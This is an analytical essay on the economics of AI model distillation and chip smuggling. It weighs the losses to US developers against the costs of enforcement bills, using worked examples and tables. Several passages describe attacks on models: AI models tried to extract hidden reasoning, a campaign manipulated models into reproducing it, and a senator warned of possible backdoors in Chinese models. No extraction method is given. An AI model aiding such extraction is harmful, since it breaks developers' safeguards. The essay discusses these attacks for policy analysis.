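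In an Anthropic experiment reported by 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. How much of the gain is lost by withholding the full reasoning depends on the student's score before any copying. If that score was 60 percent, full reasoning added 20.4 points and summaries added 11.8, so providing only summaries removed 42 percent of the gain.

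OpenAI ran a similar experiment for its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), student models trained on exact reasoning generally beat those trained on summaries in cybersecurity tests. After a light round of reinforcement learning, the models trained on exact reasoning still led when both groups had the most computing power for answering, but fell slightly behind when both had little. This fits the skeptics' view that a lab's own reinforcement learning can make up for some of the missing data.

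OpenAI also had six AI models try to extract protected reasoning, first from GPT-6 Astra with the old defenses and then from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. The last two columns below are the average number of attempts that one success would take at those rates:

| Reasoning targeted | Success rate, old | Success rate, new | Attempts, old | Attempts, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier turns of a conversation | 54.0% | 0.2% | 2 | 500 |
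| From the current turn | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4 | 111 |

This is a large improvement, and hundreds of failed attempts also make an account easier to spot. But the benchmark is internal, as O'Shei (2026) notes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. It measures how well the defenses handle the attacks those six models tried, and a determined lab may think of others.

Account bans are harder to interpret because a distiller can replace closed accounts. 新智元 reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, but how long each account lasts matters more than how many are closed. Suppose a distiller pays $20 for an account and extracts 10 million tokens a day through it. If the account stays open for ten days, it adds 20 cents to the cost of each million tokens. If the developer closes it after two hours, it adds $24, which is more than the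 $15 assumed earlier for the tokens themselves. According to 许, Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after an attack began. That is better evidence of higher costs than the tens of thousands of accounts it has closed in total.

### The campaign OpenAI stopped in July

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes how the campaign's operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing reasoning that the company normally hides. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to customers' stored conversations.

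Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI traced the earliest activity to July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the pattern. By July 28, when it says it "fully disrupted" the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, and it wasn't sure that all the activity was connected.

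OpenAI did not say how much reasoning the operators obtained, so an analyst can't work out how much loss the disruption prevented. At Lambert's upper figure of 25,000 tokens per exchange, the 16,000 prompts would have produced at most 400 million tokens, about a tenth of the dataset that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But the campaign was growing quickly, so most of the benefit may have come from stopping it before it got much larger.

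Stopping the operators also did not immediately close the route they had used. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and 新智元 reports that it was fixed in September. Someone else could have used it in between. OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same weakness.

### Where distillers and smugglers go next

When enforcement closes one route, offenders may move to another. Economists call this displacement, and it is the main reason one company's results can't represent the national result.

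The easiest way for distillers to get around enforcement is to switch providers. The joint advisory describes distillers that spread their requests over several American developers and switch automatically when one route fails. It lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among Moonshot's sources. The distillers also check the quality of the answers they receive, so a developer that quietly degrades its answers may only cause them to switch sooner. According to 许, Anthropic warns that one company's defenses could be ineffective if other developers don't protect their models.

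Smugglers can also move between countries. A network that loses its Malaysian front company can open another in a country that BIS's new license requirements don't cover, so an analyst should check whether chip imports rise in neighboring countries after a crackdown.

Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this an "elusive vector". The developer sees only ordinary use by an honest customer, so it doesn't count these tokens as extracted. The data is probably worth less to a lab than answers to its own queries, because the lab can't choose the questions.

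Finally, a lab can train on an open-weight model that was itself distilled from the original. This leaves no traffic for an American developer to detect.

A worked example shows how much these moves can matter. Suppose a rival collects 100 units of data, 40 from provider A, 30 from B, 20 from C and 10 from purchased conversations. Provider A then introduces defenses that cut extraction from its own models by 90 percent:

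1. The rival loses 36 units, so its total falls by 36 percent.
2. It replaces 60 percent of the missing data from the other sources. Its total is now 85.6 units, a fall of 14.4 percent.
3. Extra data becomes less useful as a lab collects more. If the benefit grows with the square root of the data, it falls by 7.5 percent.

If distillation had been saving the rival two months, enforcement reduces that saving by four or five days. Each month of lead is worth $0.83 billion a year, so American developers keep about $125 million a year in profit that they would otherwise have lost. Applying the 90 percent directly to the $1.7 billion annual loss would have given $1.5 billion, or twelve times as much.

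Suppose all three providers cut extraction by 90 percent at the same time, and the rival can replace only a quarter of what it loses. The rival then has 39 units left, and its benefit falls by 37 percent. This prevents about $620 million in losses a year, five times as much as provider A prevents alone.

The 60 percent replacement rate is invented, but developers have records that could help estimate a real one. Anthropic first applied one safeguard only to new accounts, then extended it to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Any rise in extraction through older accounts while only new ones had the safeguard would measure displacement within one company. Comparing several developers' records for the same weeks would show how much extraction moved between developers.

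### Why early spending may do most of the good

The first dollars spent on enforcement often prevent the most loss because investigators can start with the largest offenders. Alibaba and MiniMax made 92 percent of the 45 million exchanges that Anthropic has attributed to four Chinese labs. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged chip diversion on Epoch AI's list. Once an agency has shut down networks of that size, it may have to work just as hard to catch much smaller ones. Technical defenses also have diminishing returns. OpenAI cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 54.0 to 0.2 percent, so further work can lower it by at most another 0.2 percentage points on that test.

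A simple way to model this is to assume that each additional sum *h* halves the loss that enforcement could still prevent:

Remaining loss = L<sub>min</sub> + (L(0) − L<sub>min</sub>) × 2<sup>−C/*h*</sup>

L<sub>min</sub> is the loss that no amount of enforcement would prevent, and C is the extra annual spending. If L(0) is $100 million, L<sub>min</sub> is $40 million and *h* is $10 million, the first $10 million of extra spending prevents $30 million of loss, the second prevents $15 million and the third prevents $7.5 million. These amounts are close to the figures for the imaginary country.

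The best budget in this case is about $21 million, which prevents $46 million of loss. If enforcement is half as effective (*h* is $20 million), the best budget is still about $21 million, but it prevents only $31 million. An analyst who is unsure how well enforcement works may therefore be able to recommend a sensible budget but badly misestimate its benefits.

The first money spent on enforcement doesn't always prevent the most loss. If smuggling is profitable until officials seize 21 percent of shipments, raising the seizure rate from 0.5 to 5 percent may persuade few smugglers to quit, while raising it from 18 to 22 percent could persuade many. In the example with three providers, the defenses also achieve much more once all three take part. A small budget is therefore probably better spent closing a few routes that are expensive to replace than spread over every route, where it could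 achieve very little. The largest offenders aren't always the most harmful; for example, the Chinese military's chip orders are small.

The benefits of enforcement also wear off as offenders adapt. OpenAI called the method used against it in July "novel", and another new method could undo some of the improvement Anthropic and OpenAI measured in the autumn. An estimate that projects a 90 percent cut over several years should include the cost of renewing the defenses, or assume that the cut shrinks.

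## Comparing losses with enforcement costs, and who bears each

In the sales example, American developers lose about $2.0 billion a year to distillation. About $1.5 billion of that is a loss to the United States, before counting any gain to American buyers who switch. This national loss consists of $1.20 billion in profit on displaced sales and $0.33 billion in price cuts for foreign customers.

By comparison, the Congressional Budget Office expects the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act to cost the government $7 million in 2028. The Chip Security Act would cost $2 million that year, and H.R. 7003, the bill to hire technical experts, $10 million. The total is $19 million, so the three bills would pay for themselves if they prevented 1.2 percent of the loss. If distillation saves Chinese labs two months, preventing that share would mean delaying them by less than a day. Only the Model Theft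 Act deals directly with distillation, and it would pay for itself if it prevented about 0.5 percent of the loss.

The threshold is this low because $19 million leaves out nearly everything that companies and their customers would pay. The Congressional Budget Office expects both the Chip Security Act and the Model Theft Act to lead BIS to deny more export licenses, and an American company can lose a sale with each denial.

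Suppose forgone sales and other friction cost $500 million a year. No published estimate supports this assumption. It is close to the $470 million total of four illustrative costs from the enforcement examples: $300 million in profit on lawful sales that nervous exporters turn down, $100 million from customers who refuse identity checks, $50 million from wrongful account bans and $20 million for running the checks.

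The full cost is then $519 million, and the threshold rises to 34 percent. In the earlier example, three American developers acting together cut the benefit of distillation by 37 percent, while one acting alone cut it by 7.5 percent. The package would pay for itself only if nearly everything went well.

Subtracting the $0.50 billion that American buyers gain by switching reduces the national loss to $1.03 billion and raises the threshold to 50 percent, which is more than even the three developers achieved together. On lost profit alone, the package is therefore justified only if the analyst leaves out American buyers' gains.

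### Adding chips, research and security

Diverted chips add to the loss in three ways. First, they help Chinese labs catch up one to seven months sooner. Three months is a reasonable middle value, and adding the two months from distillation gives five. But in the earlier calculation of what a month of lead is worth, only the first three months of any delay counted for much. Distillation already accounts for two of those, so diverted chips add one month, whether they save the Chinese labs one month or seven.

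That month is worth $0.83 billion a year to the developers. If American customers gain the same share of it as they do with distillation, the national loss is about half that, $0.42 billion.

Diverted chips also serve customers, which adds $0.10 billion after removing the overlap with distillation. Some American buyers also have to wait because chips went to smugglers. If they valued those chips at 10 percent above the price, they lose $0.40 billion a year.

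The middle case assumes that developers leave their research spending unchanged, so lost innovation is zero. Having five months' less warning before attackers get a capable hacking model costs $0.50 billion, assuming a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion attack. Offsetting five months of Chinese military progress takes $2.5 billion of equipment, or $0.18 billion a year at a 7 percent discount rate.

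The complete estimate, in billions of dollars a year, is:

| Loss to the United States | Low | Middle | High | Where the inputs come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost to distillation | 0 | 1.53 | 4.60 | Industry sales scaled up from OpenAI's reported revenue; the rest assumed |
| Gains to American buyers who switch | 0 | −0.50 | −1.58 | Assumed 70% saving, half of it offset by lower quality |
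| Extra months gained from diverted chips | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | Months from Epoch AI's smuggling estimate; value of a month assumed |
| Diverted chips that serve customers | 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 | CNAS's 6% share and ChinaTalk's 25% |
| American buyers who wait for chips | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Volume from Epoch AI; value above price assumed |
| Lost innovation | 0 | 0 | 4.70 | Assumed |
| Cyberattacks | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Assumed |
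| Military progress | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.46 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **0.56** | **2.63** | **10.52** | |

The two decimal places are only there so that readers can check the sums.

In the low case, distillation saves Chinese labs no time and diverted chips save them one month. In the high case, rivals displace 15 percent of American sales and force a 5 percent price cut, with distillation responsible for half of each effect, and research falls in proportion to the developers' profit. Only three months of time saved matter commercially, and distillation alone saves six in the high case, so the extra time saved by diverted chips adds no commercial loss. The cyberattack loss is capped at $1.00 billion because thirteen months' less notice would otherwise account for more than the entire 1 percent chance of an attack.

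Adding the middle values one at a time shows how the threshold moves:

| Losses counted | Total ($ billion) | Share to prevent to cover $519 million |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost to distillation | 1.53 | 34% |
| After gains to American buyers | 1.03 | 50% |
| With diverted chips | 1.95 | 27% |
| With lost innovation | 1.95 | 27% |
| With security | 2.63 | 20% |

If enforcement prevents 25 percent of the loss, an assumed value between the 7.5 and 37 percent above, the package costs more than the commercial losses it prevents. Its benefits exceed its costs only when security losses are included, and then by about $140 million a year. That margin is thin and depends on a guessed probability.

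### Which inputs change the verdict

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. It shows net benefits in millions of dollars a year, compared with +140 when every input is at its middle value.

| Input | Less favorable value | Result | More favorable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cost of enforcement | $1.42 billion | −780 | $100 million | +540 |
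| Share of loss prevented | 7.5% | −320 | 37% | +450 |
| Chip diversion | None | −190 | – | – |
| Research response to lost profit | Rises 2% | −60 | Falls 4% | +540 |
| Quality of Chinese models | Equal to American ones | +10 | So low that switchers gain nothing | +260 |
| Time saved by distillation | None | +30 | – | – |
| Chance of a severe cyberattack | Ten times lower | +30 | Ten times higher | +1,260 |
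| American AI sales | $75 billion | +40 | $150 billion | +330 |

The first four inputs can reverse the verdict on their own. The other four can't, though most pairs of them would.

The private cost matters most in the low case. The $1.42 billion is the $500 million plus two possible costs from the enforcement examples: $750 million if location checks drive away 1 percent of Nvidia's foreign buyers, and $170 million for a higher chance of Chinese mineral bans. If the private cost were close to zero, the $19 million would be easy to justify, because preventing 7.5 percent of the loss in the low case is worth $42 million. It makes sense to judge each measure separately, because hiring engineers for BIS causes far less friction than mandatory trackers or sanctions on a company like Alibaba.

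The total depends little on whether distillation saves the Chinese labs any time. If it saves none, diverted chips account for all three of the months that matter, and the total falls only from $2.6 billion to $2.2 billion. But this applies only to a package that stops both smuggling and distillation. Distillation defenses alone would lose nearly all their benefit if distillation saved no time.

The estimate also bases losses on late-2026 sales, while the bills' costs are for 2028. If American AI sales keep growing, the thresholds will fall.

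### Reporting the range and avoiding double counting

US agencies follow a standard sequence for this kind of analysis, described in the White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer on Circular A-4. They put dollar values on costs and benefits, discount them, evaluate the effects that have no dollar value, and then describe the uncertainty. The 2003 Circular calls for a formal probability analysis when a rule's effects reach $1 billion a year. With $0.66 billion in benefits and $0.52 billion in costs, this package is near that threshold.

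The range of $0.6 billion to $10.5 billion is too wide, because all the low values or all the high ones are unlikely to occur together. If lost profit, diverted chips, lost innovation and security losses varied independently, the usual approximation (the square root of the sum of the squared deviations) would give about $1.4 billion to $7.8 billion. But lost profit, lost innovation and security losses all rise if distillation saves more time than expected, so a simulation should draw the number of months saved once and use it for all three.

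A fair summary of the loss gives the middle value with the range. It also says that lost innovation makes up 45 percent of the high total and that its size is an assumption. It includes the total without security as well, which is $1.95 billion in the middle case. Reporting only that the loss is "up to $10.5 billion" would be accurate, but it would repeat the mistake behind the $600 billion figure for stolen intellectual property.

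Discount rates need to be consistent across losses and enforcement costs. OMB's Circular A-94 covers federal spending, while A-4 covers regulations. OMB withdrew its 2023 revision of A-4, but its similar revision of A-94 was still in force when Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* compared the two. An analyst who follows both circulars could therefore discount BIS's budget at one rate and the benefits of its rules at another. The choice barely affects the estimate here. At 3 percent instead of 7, the military line falls from $0.18 billion to $0.08 billion.

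Double counting is a bigger danger. Valuing the two months lost to distillation and the three lost to diversion separately would give $4.2 billion, but the developers can lose only three months in total, worth $2.5 billion. The officials' figure of up to $6 billion is another estimate of lost profit, so it can replace the estimate of the developers' loss but not be added to it.

A good way to catch such errors is to write next to each line who loses the money and in what event. If two lines have the same loser and the same event, one should probably be removed. This also shows who gains.

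### Who loses and who gains

| Party | Under weak enforcement | Under strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| American AI developers and their investors | Lose about $2.0 billion a year in profit | Recover part of it, but pay for defenses and lose some honest customers |
| American chipmakers | Earn money on diverted chips | Lose those sales once supply catches up with demand |
| American cloud companies | Earn money hosting Chinese open-weight models | Lose that income if sanctions cover the models, but may win business from foreign data centers |
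| American start-ups and other users of cheap models | Save about $1.0 billion a year, but face more cyberattacks | Get models somewhat later, or lose them entirely under a ban |
| Taxpayers | Pay for extra defense equipment | Pay $19 million a year for the bills, plus any expansion of BIS |
| Allied countries | Get cheaper models and share the security risk | Bear the cost of matching controls and may lose sales to China |
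| Poorer countries | Get cheaper models | Face license delays and lose some data center business |
| Chinese companies | AI labs save time and research costs; chipmakers compete with smuggled Nvidia chips | AI labs fall further behind; chipmakers gain customers |

American users gain $1.0 billion, half from switching to Chinese models and half from price cuts by American developers. Users in other countries gain about $0.7 billion. A few developers bear the whole $2.0 billion loss, while millions of people share the gains. If 10 million Americans shared the $1.0 billion equally, each would get $100 a year, which is probably too little to make them write to Congress. Developers will therefore usually lobby more than users, even when the sums are similar.

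November's remote-access rule shows how enforcement can also shift business between countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement applies to later changes in how a data center uses its chips, so a Malaysian operator that starts with local customers may need a license if it then rents enough capacity to Chinese companies. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers. Qualifying American-owned buyers don't need the new country licenses, which gives an American cloud company in Malaysia an advantage over a local competitor. That advantage would be a gain in a US estimate but a loss in a Malaysian one.

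Under the 2003 Circular A-4, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, and agencies describe the distribution separately. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the withdrawn 2023 revision recommended distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. These weights would probably weaken the case for enforcement somewhat, because investors in AI companies tend to be richer than the people who choose a model for its price.

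### The dispute over open-weight models in July 2026

These interests became public after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and news reports suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter against restricting open-weight models, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). None of the letter's 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories as of August 2.

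The letter's economic argument is mostly about U, the gain to users. Companies can run a cheap model for ordinary work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems, and they are less likely to be locked into one supplier. The signatories also asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and investment in shared datasets and tools. If the government provides these, taxpayers will pay and many of the signatories will benefit.

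Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. That fits Nvidia and the coding company Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models. In Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone would welcome it.

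This explains the first 25 signatories better than the later ones. Google and OpenAI both depend mainly on closed models, and both signed over the following weekend. OpenAI had also been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried more about the government deciding which models a company can offer. That is plausible, since the government had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. Public pressure may have mattered too, since it had become news that Google and OpenAI hadn't signed.

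Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using these models would protect US AI companies from competition without stopping the Chinese military or criminals. He called instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. His argument against a ban is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, though the measures he supports would still help the company.

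The technology blogger Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That looks exaggerated as a criticism of the distillation crackdown, because losing about two months would leave Chinese models cheap and still useful. It is a stronger criticism of the chip measures, because Moonshot itself expects much slower releases if it loses all overseas computing. Masnick also argues that restrictions would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese tools. If so, American developers would lose future sales abroad, though no one has yet estimated how much.

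Start-ups had the most to lose. Nearly 200 of them, organized as the Little Tech Association, asked the administration for targeted safeguards, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. One founder, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. Doshi has a direct stake, but a rough calculation shows why the start-ups organized. In the sales example, distillation accounts for 30 percent of the Chinese models' effect, so ending it would cost American users about $1.0 billion a year, whereas a ban that removed Chinese competition from the US market would cost them about $3.3 billion.

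American developers would gain about $4.1 billion from such a ban, leaving the country with a calculated net gain of $0.7 billion. But the example leaves out users who could never have paid American prices, probably including many of those start-ups, and counting their losses could easily reverse the result.

Senator Tom Cotton took the opposite side from the start-ups. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Cotton (2026) proposed stricter chip controls and a ban on government contractors using Chinese models. He warned that these models might contain hidden backdoors and that they write less secure code for American users. These security losses come from using Chinese models, whether or not their makers used distillation.

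Cotton also cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of US start-ups build on Chinese models. The figure is secondhand, and the letter doesn't describe the companies surveyed. If it is roughly right, it supports both sides, because greater dependence means more exposure to a backdoor and a higher cost of cutting companies off from the models.

The parties disagreed more about a ban than about distillation. The open letter supports "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, and Anthropic endorses that passage. But the evidence on particular models was disputed. Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had used GPT systems, according to Axios.

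Legislators therefore heard accurate but partial accounts, and nobody had much reason to present the total. Developers described lost profit, start-ups described users' savings, and Cotton described security risks.

### A checklist for published estimates

1. Find the baseline, and be wary if it is perfect enforcement.
2. Check whose losses the total includes. A company's loss can be twice the country's.
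3. Make sure the figure is annual profit, not revenue or a fall in market value.
4. Trace the largest component to its original source, and see whether that source measured it or guessed.
5. Look for what the rival would have done without the copied data or diverted chips.
6. Subtract the gains to users, cloud companies and chip sellers.
7. Look for the same loss under two names.
8. Add the enforcement costs that fall outside the government's budget.
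9. Ask what share of the loss enforcement would prevent, and compare it with the share needed to cover the cost.
10. Change the least certain input to a value that a critic would choose. If the conclusion reverses, the estimate is really an argument about that input.
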